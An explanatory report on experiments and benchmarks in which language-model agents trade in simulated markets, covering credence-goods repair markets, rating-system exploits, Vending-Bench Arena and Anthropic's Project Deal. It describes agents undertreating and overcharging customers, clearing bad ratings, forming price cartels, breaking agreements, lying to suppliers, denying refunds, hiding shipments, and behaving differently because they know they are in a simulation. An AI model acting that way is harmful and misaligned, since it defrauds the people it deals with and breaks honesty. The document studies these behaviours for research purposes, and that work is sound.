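In the mock shop, a buying agent could compare the products on the page, but buyers of some services don't know what they need. Economists call these services credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a car with a leaking cooler. The owner can't tell whether the cooler needs a new gasket or has to be replaced. If the mechanic replaces the whole cooler and the leak stops, she still doesn't know whether a gasket would have been enough.

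Fraud is common in real markets where sellers know more than buyers. In one field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language-model agents would also exploit their customers' ignorance.

### Three frauds and why markups matter

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested a market with 936 students. Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only the small problem, while an expensive treatment costs 6 and solves either. The seller posts a price for each treatment, examines the buyer, then decides which treatment to provide and what to charge.

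The market allows three kinds of fraud. In undertreatment, the seller gives the cheap treatment for a big problem, so the buyer pays and still has the problem. In overtreatment, the seller gives the expensive treatment for a small problem, which works but wastes 4. In overcharging, the seller gives the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the seller, although buyers who fear it may stay away.

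A seller's incentive to cheat depends on his markup (price minus cost) on each treatment. The last column of this table assumes that half the buyers have a big problem, that a solution is worth 10 to them, and that the seller provides whichever treatment earns him more.

| Prices | Markup on cheap treatment | Markup on expensive treatment | Seller's best choice | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
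| 4 and 8 | 2 | 2 | No reason to cheat | 4 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 2 | Overtreat | 2 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 2 | Undertreat | −1 |

A buyer who understands markups should therefore prefer the seller charging 4 and 8 to the one charging 3 and 8, who looks cheaper.

This only works if the buyer can see which treatment she received, a condition called verifiability. Otherwise a seller who posts prices of 4 and 8 can give the cheap treatment, charge 8 and earn 6. Another safeguard is liability, a rule that the seller must solve the buyer's problem. It prevents undertreatment, but the seller can still overtreat or overcharge.

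The students rarely set the markups that the theory suggests. When buyers could see the treatment but had only one seller available, sellers posted equal markups in about 4% of cases, and even then the overtreatment rate was 40%. Sellers most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains equally if the seller were honest but make undertreatment more profitable.

### A market of GPT-5.1 agents

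Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, rebuilt this market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. She can pay for a treatment and gain 10 if it works, or stay out and receive 1.6. Unlike the restaurants in Magentic Marketplace, the sellers can't send persuasive messages, so buyers can rely only on posted prices and their own experience.

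The researchers compared markets with no safeguard, with verifiability and with liability. They also gave some sellers no stated objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the total payoff of both. They used neutral labels such as "Player A" and avoided moral language in the instructions. But they also told every agent to act as a participant and find a strategy, so even the sellers without a stated objective had some encouragement to play for profit. The hotel-booking simulation discussed later has a similar problem.

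For each combination of rule and objective, the researchers ran 50 markets lasting one round. They also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds per condition, which left out liability but compared anonymous sellers with sellers who had a reputation. Reputation was private, so a buyer could recognise a seller who had treated her before but couldn't see how he had treated anyone else. Sellers decided how they would treat each buyer before the buyers chose, so the researchers could record intended fraud even when nobody bought anything.

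### When buyers and sellers meet once

Without safeguards, most of the one-round markets broke down. Sellers without an objective posted average prices of 5 and 8, and self-interested sellers posted 5 and 7. Both groups always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. A buyer who expects this from the first group would lose 3 on average, paying 8 for an even chance of gaining 10. No buyer went to either group.

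Sellers told to be fair got no customers either, though they mostly planned to be honest. At their average prices of 4 and 8, an honest seller leaves the buyer with 4 on average, well above the 1.6 for staying out, but buyers couldn't see the sellers' instructions. Only sellers maximising the total payoff attracted buyers, by charging about 2 and 6, which barely covers the costs.

Disclosing a seller's objective might solve this problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an earlier one-round experiment in which human sellers could let a language model decide for them and choose its objective. When human buyers could see the objective, sellers who told their models to consider others outcompeted the rest, and the market did better than one with only humans. The gain disappeared when sellers could hide the objective. A real market would also need some way to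 stop sellers from lying about it.

With liability, every buyer in the GPT-5.1 markets bought a treatment and had their problem solved, whatever the sellers' objective. But the self-interested sellers and those without an objective charged about 8 for either treatment, which left the buyer with 2 and the seller with an average of 4. In theory, competition should have pushed the price down to 5, leaving the buyer with 5 and the seller with 1.

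Buyers' choices show most clearly in the markets with verifiability, where all of them bought from sellers without an objective. These sellers charged about 4 and 7. Their markups of 2 and 1 made undertreatment more profitable, and they did plan to undertreat. A buyer could therefore expect a gain of only 5 − 4 = 1, less than she would get by staying out of the market. No buyer went to the self-interested sellers, who charged about 5 and 9 and so had equal markups. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at prices and ignored markups.

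The second choice is weaker evidence than the first, because the buyers were right to avoid the self-interested sellers, who planned to cheat despite their equal markups. Distrust, the higher prices or both may have put the buyers off. But buyers who distrusted sellers in general would also have refused 4 and 7.

### Sixteen rounds with the same players

When the market lasted 16 rounds, sellers soon cut their prices and most buyers entered. With self-interested sellers, nearly all buyers were taking part by the fourth round. The fraud continued, as this table shows for markets without verifiability. The first two columns give the share of customers with a big problem who got the cheap treatment. The last two give the share of customers correctly given the cheap treatment who were charged for the expensive one.

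| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous | Undertreatment, with reputation | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, self-interested | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

These rates cover only the sellers that buyers chose. Across all sellers without an objective, reputation reduced intended undertreatment by about six percentage points and intended overcharging by about two. Across all self-interested sellers, it reduced intended undertreatment by less than one point and intended overcharging by about two.

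Buyers could have punished undertreatment, since a buyer who pays and gains nothing knows the treatment failed. In markets with reputation, she also knows which seller was responsible. But the GPT-5.1 buyers kept buying once prices were low enough. The students reacted more strongly, at least in markets without liability where they couldn't choose their seller. They bought in 57% of rounds after a successful treatment and in 32% after undertreatment.

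The low prices also made honesty unprofitable. In the market with reputation, the sellers without an objective who attracted customers charged on average about 2.3 for the cheap treatment and 4.7 for the expensive one. At those prices, an honest seller earns 0.3 on a small problem and loses 1.3 on a big one, so buyers who chose the cheapest sellers were choosing ones who could make money only by cheating. Verifiability didn't help, because buyers still went to sellers who priced the expensive treatment below its cost. Both the self-interested sellers and those without an objective undertreated at least 97% of customers with big problems.

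### Who gained from repetition

Erlei and Meub report that repeated markets produced more welfare than one-round markets, in which four buyers who all stay out receive only 6.4 in total. Reputation seems to reduce welfare when sellers are self-interested. Buyers and sellers in those markets together earned 15.2 per round when sellers were anonymous and 9.8 when they had a reputation. Reputation seems to help when sellers have no objective, as combined earnings were then 14.6 with anonymous sellers and 20.2 with reputation.

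These totals don't fit the stated odds. If half the customers have small problems and all get the cheap treatment, a trade creates an average of 5 − 2 = 3, so four trades create 12. The anonymous self-interested market reportedly averaged 15.2, even though only two-thirds of buyers traded and the sellers undertreated everyone with a big problem. That requires about 69% of customers to have had small problems, compared with about 47% in the market with reputation. Most of the apparent harm from reputation therefore probably comes from chance differences in buyers' problems.

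With even odds, the same trading and fraud rates would give welfare of about 10 per round without reputation and 11 with it. Both are still above 6.4, so repetition did improve welfare. But a buyer who paid the average price of about 4 could expect to gain only 1, so the sellers would have taken all of the improvement.

The surplus went to buyers instead when sellers were instructed to consider them. In the anonymous markets without verifiability, buyers gained an average of 5.6 per round from the fair sellers, who roughly broke even. They gained 6.2 from the sellers who maximised the total payoff, and those sellers lost 0.8. With verifiability, the fair sellers made a profit of about 1 per round, while their buyers still gained about 4.

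### Agents compared with students

The agents' markets were much more concentrated than the students'. A student seller with any customers served about 1.5 of the four buyers on average, while a GPT-5.1 seller typically served about three. Students paid between 5.2 and 5.8 on average, but buyers in the agent markets usually paid between 2.7 and 4.7. A difference in the rules may explain part of the price gap, because student sellers received 1.6 in a round without customers, while agent sellers received nothing and so had more reason to undercut each other.

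Erlei and Meub describe reputation as more reliable among humans than among agents. But Dulleck and colleagues found that when students could already choose among sellers, adding reputation increased trade and had virtually no other effect. In theory, reputation could have done more, because some sellers could charge 5 in the first nine rounds and treat buyers properly often enough to keep them coming back. The students mostly missed this opportunity, and the agents missed it too.

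### Public ratings and fixed prices

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes price competition from its simulated market. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. The platform sets the price according to the quality a seller advertises. Sellers choose what to produce and how much, but they can deceive buyers only by misstating quality.

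| What the seller delivers | Cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 2 | 8 | 6 | −4 |

Buyers discover the true quality only after they buy, so the products are what economists call experience goods, of which wine is the usual example. Buyers then rate the seller thumbs up or thumbs down, and everyone can see the totals after a delay. A seller can clear a bad record by re-entering the market under a new identity. Fraud in this market resembles undertreatment, but there is no equivalent of selling someone an unnecessary repair.

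The researchers tested five known weaknesses of rating systems and reported how often the sellers showed an intention to exploit each one:

| Weakness | Rate |
|---|---|
| Cheating in the last round, when future ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entering to clear a bad record | 63% |
| Cheating at the start, before buyers have any information | 43% |
| Building a good record cheaply in order to exploit it later | 23% |
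| Cheating during the delay before ratings appear | 16% |

Lei and colleagues call this autonomous exploitation. The agents had no instructions to cheat, but the rates come from interview questions with two possible answers, one of which was the exploit, so the agents didn't have to think of it themselves. The last-round question was whether a seller would switch to low quality, which is only fraud if the seller also lies about the quality. The question about building a record was whether sellers would lower their prices, which they couldn't do in this market.

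The sellers' behavior in the market is better evidence. They cleared their records 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, and falsely labelled 26% of the units they listed. In the runs used for the main comparison, which also had ratings but no other safeguard, 13% of sales involved false labels. So the agents cheated without being asked to, but much less often than they could have.

### Sellers who stake money on their claims

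The researchers then added a warrant, a deposit that a seller can stake on a claim. A seller who warrants a product as high quality puts up 8. After the purchase, the buyer can pay 1 to challenge the claim. If the claim is false, the buyer receives the 8, and the seller, who would otherwise have made 6 on the lie, loses 2. If the claim is true, the seller keeps the deposit and the buyer loses the fee.

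Lying is less profitable than honesty when the probability that a buyer challenges a false claim is above one in four. If that probability is p, lying brings an average profit of 6 − 8p, compared with 4 for honesty. The buyer has a good reason to challenge, because she already knows that the product is bad and will recover more than she pays.

These are the averages from five runs of each market:

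| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |
| High-quality units, honestly labelled | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality units, honestly labelled | 95 | 83 |
| Low-quality units, sold as high | 46 | 14 |

False sales fell by about 70%, but most of the buyers' gain (594 of 709) came from the larger supply of high-quality products. Sellers spent about 92% of their production budget when they could offer warrants, compared with 64% in the market with only ratings. It isn't clear why sellers in the ratings-only market left so much unspent, since they sold every unit they listed.

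The totals also suggest that no seller ever lost a deposit. The sellers' profit with warrants is exactly what all the sales would bring if each of the 14 false ones earned the full 6. Either the sellers didn't put a warrant on those products or the buyers didn't challenge them. The warrant therefore seems to have worked by deterring dishonest sellers rather than penalizing them, perhaps because the prompt stated how much they could lose.

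Five runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, and Lei and colleagues draw conclusions only about its direction. In further tests, sellers could talk to each other and read messages about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt. In these tests, markets with only ratings had just 7 to 10 false sales per run, and warrants raised sellers' profit by 2% to 6%, compared with 32% in the main test. Warrants nearly eliminated false sales in the fee and debt scenarios, but in the price-war scenario there were 8.0 false sales with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

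### Does reputation keep sellers honest?

The GPT-4o sellers, with public ratings, cheated much less than the GPT-5.1 sellers who had no objective or a selfish one. Lei and colleagues had no market without ratings for comparison, so we can't tell whether the ratings restrained the GPT-4o sellers. The buyers had enough money to buy everything and did, so a low rating couldn't reduce a seller's income, and the most profitable strategy was to lie about every unit. The sellers may have cheated less because they were told in their prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

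Erlei and Meub compared markets with and without reputation, and reputation made little difference to fraud by these sellers. Buyers could judge sellers only from their own experience, which is weaker than a public record. Prices are probably more important, because a good reputation is worth protecting only if honest business will be profitable later. An honest seller of high-quality goods earned 4 per unit when prices were fixed, but honest sellers in the GPT-5.1 markets lost money because of price competition.

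The two studies also used different models, prompts and goods, so this explanation needs a direct test. One could keep the fixed prices, give buyers too little money to buy everything, and run the market with and without ratings. Lei and colleagues plan to test markets with scarce demand.

Liability and warrants had more effect than reputation in these experiments, partly because the program enforced them perfectly. It detected every unsolved problem and false label, whereas a real buyer often can't prove that a seller was negligent. A warrant might still work against undertreatment, because a car that keeps leaking shows that the repair failed. It would do little against overtreatment, because an owner whose new cooler works has no reason to challenge the mechanic.

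## Competing vending machines: price agreements and broken promises in Vending-Bench Arena

The GPT-5.1 sellers in the repair market undercut one another until honest sellers lost money. Sellers who can write to each other can avoid this by agreeing on a minimum price. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI models run businesses, has seen agents do this many times in a simulated vending-machine market. The agents were told to make money, and some came up with price-fixing on their own, but many of the agreements didn't last.

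### One machine for a year

Vending-Bench 2 gives a single agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers quote outrageous prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

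One line in the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) affects how to read every result. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives it as "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". This makes money the only measure of success, though it doesn't instruct the agent to lie or fix prices. A human manager with the same instruction might also treat refunds as optional. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a blog post about the February runs, quotes a stronger line, "Do whatever it takes", so the prompt may have contained both lines or changed between rounds.

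Misconduct in these runs shows what a model does when its instructions put profit above everything. A real company would probably also tell its agent to obey the law, and the same model might then behave differently. This matters less when comparing models in the same round, since they all have the same goal.

### Several machines in one place

Vending-Bench Arena puts rival machines, each run by a different model, at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. The business publication Inc. Russia reported that in the July 2026 round, the machines stood side by side on a busy tourist street. The agents knew that their rivals were also AI systems, but each used a human pseudonym, so none knew which model it was writing to.

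Two features of the Arena make price agreements both tempting and fragile. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so a seller undercut by a cent can lose nearly all its sales. Also, nobody enforces the agreements. Agents can report unfair behaviour to a "management", but in July it accepted the complaints and never acted on them, so an agent that breaks a promise only has to worry about how its rivals will respond.

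### Opus 4.6 and its successors

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record for a single machine, averaging a balance of just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, it organised a price agreement, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. Andon Labs later said Opus 4.6 was one of several Claude models that lied to suppliers about cheaper offers from rival suppliers.

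An agent could do well without any of this. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's tactics as clean and reports that Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That account relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but later reports from Andon Labs support it. They describe the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers as accurate, and in five Arena games in June, GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices.

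Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Andon Labs found no sign of the earlier deception, but some price-fixing continued. In one case the agent accepted a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened a price war against agents that charged less than the agreed price.

Andon Labs' list of Opus 4.8's mistakes suggests that poor management, rather than its refusal to lie, cost it money. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. It did much better when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", perhaps because it then filled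 its working memory less often and forgot less.

### Nine cartels in twelve runs

Some of the older behavior reappeared in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it still finished last even though Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals.

Because five games are so few, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in its other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time, so the result suggests a real difference but does not establish one.

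Part of the gap may come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make a deal. But after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails, Fable 5 still sent messages about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's written reasoning was inconsistent. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, when penny-by-penny price cuts were eating into its profits, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival called Owen, which could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

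### The July game

The best-known round took place in July, with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six games. It tried to divide the market by product type and agreed on minimum prices while planning to undercut its partners on the most profitable items. It also became a wholesaler, offering rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified and threatening a price war if they refused.

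But GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement, which TechCrunch described in a passage that Reece (2026) reposted. All three agents were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then reported Opus 5 to the management and demanded a penalty.

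Inc. Russia counts 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke over the six games, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These totals don't show how reliable each model was, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break.

Some press reports also confused two scores. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance as $11,182 after a year of "competitive" operation, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) calls it the winner based on the same figure. Opus 5 earned that amount when it had no competitors. According to TechFeed, it finished second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400. The mistake makes it look as though the model that broke the most agreements won easily.

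This table compares balances from the July round with those from Andon Labs' September round.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Price agreements in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | Proposed the first one, broke two |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | Took part in all six games, broke 11 |
| Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 | Took part, broke one |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | None |
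| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | None |

Every model with scores for both settings earned less in the Arena than alone, as expected when neighbours compete for the same customers. The July agreements don't seem to have protected anyone's profits. Opus 5 earned 37% less in the Arena than alone, while Opus 5.5, which made no agreements, earned only 12% less. The three September models made about $26,600 between them, compared with $17,600 for the July models. The September models may have been better at buying stock, though, so these results don't prove that the agreements were useless.

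### Why cheating pays, and when it doesn't

Simple arithmetic shows how a price cut like Sol's affects profit. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between machines when prices are equal. One seller's daily profit is then as follows.

| Situation | Profit per bottle | Bottles sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $0.65 | 10 | $6.50 |
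| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $0.64 | 30 | $19.20 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $0.64 | 10 | $6.40 |
| All three charge $1.50 | $0 | 10 | $0 |

An agent that cheats gives up a cent per bottle but sells three times as many, which nearly triples its profit for the day. The agreement also makes cheating easier. Without it, Sol would have had to predict its rivals' prices, but once they had promised to charge $2.15, a price of $2.14 would be enough to undercut them.

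Whether cheating pays in the long run depends on what the other sellers do afterwards and on how much the cheating seller cares about later profits. Economists express how much a seller cares about later profits as a discount factor, δ, where a dollar earned tomorrow is worth δ dollars today. The 95% weight per round in the energy-reserve benchmarks works similarly.

Suppose the other sellers respond to cheating by charging $1.50 forever, so that nobody makes any more profit. A seller who keeps the agreement earns $6.50 every day, which is worth

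6.50 + 6.50δ + 6.50δ² + … = 6.50 / (1 − δ)

A seller who cheats gets $19.20 once and nothing after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 6.50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 19.20, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 6.50 / 19.20 ≈ 0.66

An agreement is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by cheating. The threshold is about 0.49 with two sellers and about 0.90 with ten. Slow detection also raises the threshold. If the three sellers needed a week to notice cheating, it would rise from 0.66 to about 0.94 a day.

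An agent in the Arena should have little trouble with any of these thresholds, because it is judged on its final balance. A dollar earned in November counts as much as one earned in March, except that the agent can use the earlier dollar in the meantime. The punishment doesn't need to last forever either, since cheating for a day brings in an extra $12.70 and a two-day price war at $1.50 would cost the cheat $13.00.

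But a punishment only works if someone carries it out, and a rival that only matches the cheat's new price hardly punishes it. Opus 5 responded to Sol by matching its price. If all three machines had then stayed at $2.14, each would have earned only ten cents a day less than under the agreement, and Sol would have needed 127 days to lose what it had gained in one day.

The known end date is a more basic problem. On the last day of the year, rivals have no later chance to punish cheating, so every seller does best by cheating. The sellers can foresee this, so on the day before they have no future agreement to protect and should cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. If all the sellers reason this way and expect the others to do the same, no agreement will hold even for a day, however patient they are.

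The agents sometimes kept their agreements, so they evidently didn't all follow this reasoning to the end. Real vending companies don't know when their competition will end, which should make their agreements easier to sustain than those in the Arena. But they also face antitrust authorities. In the United States, competitors who agree on a minimum price can break the law even if one of them cheats, so a firm whose agent made Sol's offer could be in legal trouble whether or not the agent kept its word.

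### No cartels in September, but more lies

The results changed again in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026), which found no collusion by any of the three models in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about 30 times and rejected it each time.

All three lied to suppliers, however. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

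In one single-machine run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told another wholesaler that its supplier charged $1.00, and the wholesaler matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed these were its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

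GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to remove. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it lied to rivals as well as suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games.

So the newer models had stopped fixing prices but had not become honest in general. One possible reason is that price-fixing is an obvious, well-known offence, while exaggerating another supplier's discount looks like ordinary haggling. This kind of lie may also work better in the simulation than in a real market, where a wholesaler could ask to see an invoice before cutting its price by a quarter.

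### High prices without an agreement

Andon Labs looks for collusion by reading what the agents write. But sellers can also keep prices high without communicating, and a search for agreements would miss this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this kind of pricing in a much simpler market.

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents each sold one product for 300 periods. In every period, each agent saw past prices and its own past sales, wrote notes for itself and set a new price. The agents couldn't send messages. The researchers told them to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the other seller. They had first tested the model as the only seller in a market to check that it could find the most profitable price.

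The simulated customers followed a known formula, in which the cheaper product sells more but the more expensive one keeps some buyers, so the researchers could calculate two benchmark prices. If each product costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller can earn more by changing its price while the other's stays the same. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, is about 1.92. A price of 1.80 would be roughly 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

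The agents' prices and profits settled above the competitive level. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Agents reminded that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more set lower prices than agents without the reminder, though still above the competitive level. Further tests suggested that concern about starting a price war helped keep prices up.

Nothing comparable exists for the Arena, so we don't know what the same machines would have charged under competition and can't say how much of the $2.14 was due to the agreement. If every seller could only buy at $1.50 and every customer chose the cheapest machine, competition should push the price down to about $1.50, and both $2.15 and $2.14 would be far above that. But agents negotiate their own wholesale prices, and customers only "almost always" choose the cheapest option.

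The September result calls for the same caution, because Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 made no price agreements but could still have watched each other's prices and avoided undercutting. If the researchers in the GPT-4 pricing experiment had looked only for emails about fixing prices, they would also have found no evidence of collusion.

The Arena transcripts are better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than the prices in the GPT-4 market. Those high prices could have several causes, and the researchers needed extra tests to narrow them down, whereas an agent in the Arena explicitly proposed a price floor of $2.15 to two competitors. One could combine the two approaches by running the Arena twice with the same models, with and without email between rivals, and comparing the prices customers paid.

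### Agents that know it is a simulation

The most common objection to these findings is that the models may have been playing a game. Their written reasoning often mentions the simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 noted that the "sim" allowed messages between competitors and that its rules didn't seem to forbid coordinating prices. A model that fixes the price of water in a simulation may not be dishonest in other settings, just as a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work.

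Knowing they are in a simulation could also make agents behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes rejected collusion as "probably against the rules" and speculated about what penalties the designers might have built in. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected collusion citing "ethics and integrity". If Opus 4.8 declined only because it expected a penalty, it might collude in a market where it thought nobody was checking.

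Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation but doesn't think this makes the results irrelevant. According to Inc. Russia, he argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can do so reliably. This is a good reason to take the transcripts seriously as a warning, but it is not evidence that a model would act the same way with real customers. That evidence would have to come from real businesses, such as the shops Andon Labs also runs.

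Fable 5's refusals are harder to explain as game-playing. It lied and colluded, but it wouldn't commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. If it had decided that nothing in a simulation matters, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect. Fraud may also be closer to the examples of crime its developers trained it to refuse, and a few transcripts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

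According to TechFeed, Anthropic had presented Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before reports of its conduct in the Arena appeared. The claim and the reports may both be true, because a model can be honest in most tests and still lie in a year-long contest that scores it only on money. This is a reason to test models under the kind of instructions a business might give them.

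### A handful of games

Andon Labs based its Arena findings on five games in June, six in July and four in September. Each game is a single observation, however many messages it contains. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

Some of the differences are still too large to put down to luck. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. If the two models had been equally inclined to collude, the games would have split this way only about once in 210 times. The rates themselves are much less certain. These results are compatible with Opus 5 colluding in as few as 61% of games and Opus 5.5 in as many as 53%.

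Even the money rankings are less certain than they look. When Opus 5 set its single-machine record of $11,182, it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, but Andon Labs gives a margin of more than $1,000 on either side for both scores.

The opponents also changed from one round to the next. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a price floor, and Kimi K3, which accepted it. Opus 5.5 played against two models that made no agreements. An agent can't form a cartel alone, so part of Opus 5.5's better record may be due to its rivals. Rerunning the July game with Opus 5.5 in place of Opus 5 would show how much of the change came from the model itself.

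## A real second-hand market among employees: Project Deal

In Project Deal, Anthropic had agents buy and sell its employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. It ran versions of the market with the same people and goods, changing only the models. In some versions, certain employees unknowingly had a weaker model bargaining for them. The experiment therefore gives evidence on how much people lose by having a weaker agent and whether they notice.

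### Four markets from one set of interviews

The 69 volunteers worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into the system prompt of their own agent, which had $100 to spend. Anthropic later paid out the $100 as a gift card, plus what the person had earned from sales and minus what they had spent.

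The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging program. The software called on them in random order, and on its turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language and couldn't consult the employees they represented, even before agreeing to buy something. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way in the real world.

One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent said it was looking for a bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair for about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

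Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, using the same interviews. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees could watch one market of each kind, but they didn't learn how the markets differed, or which market's deals would be honored, until they had answered a survey.

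The real market was one of the two in which every agent ran on Opus. Its agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. So nobody lost money by being represented by Haiku. The comparison between the models comes from the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands. That probably had little effect on the bargaining, since the agents worked from the same interviews in all four markets.

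### How to isolate the effect of the model

Simply comparing the average prices that Opus and Haiku sellers received could have misled Anthropic, because the sellers had different goods. If the owner of a snowboard had happened to get Opus and the owner of some ping-pong balls had got Haiku, Opus would have looked like the better negotiator. Random assignment makes such accidents less likely, but with only 69 people they can still distort the results.

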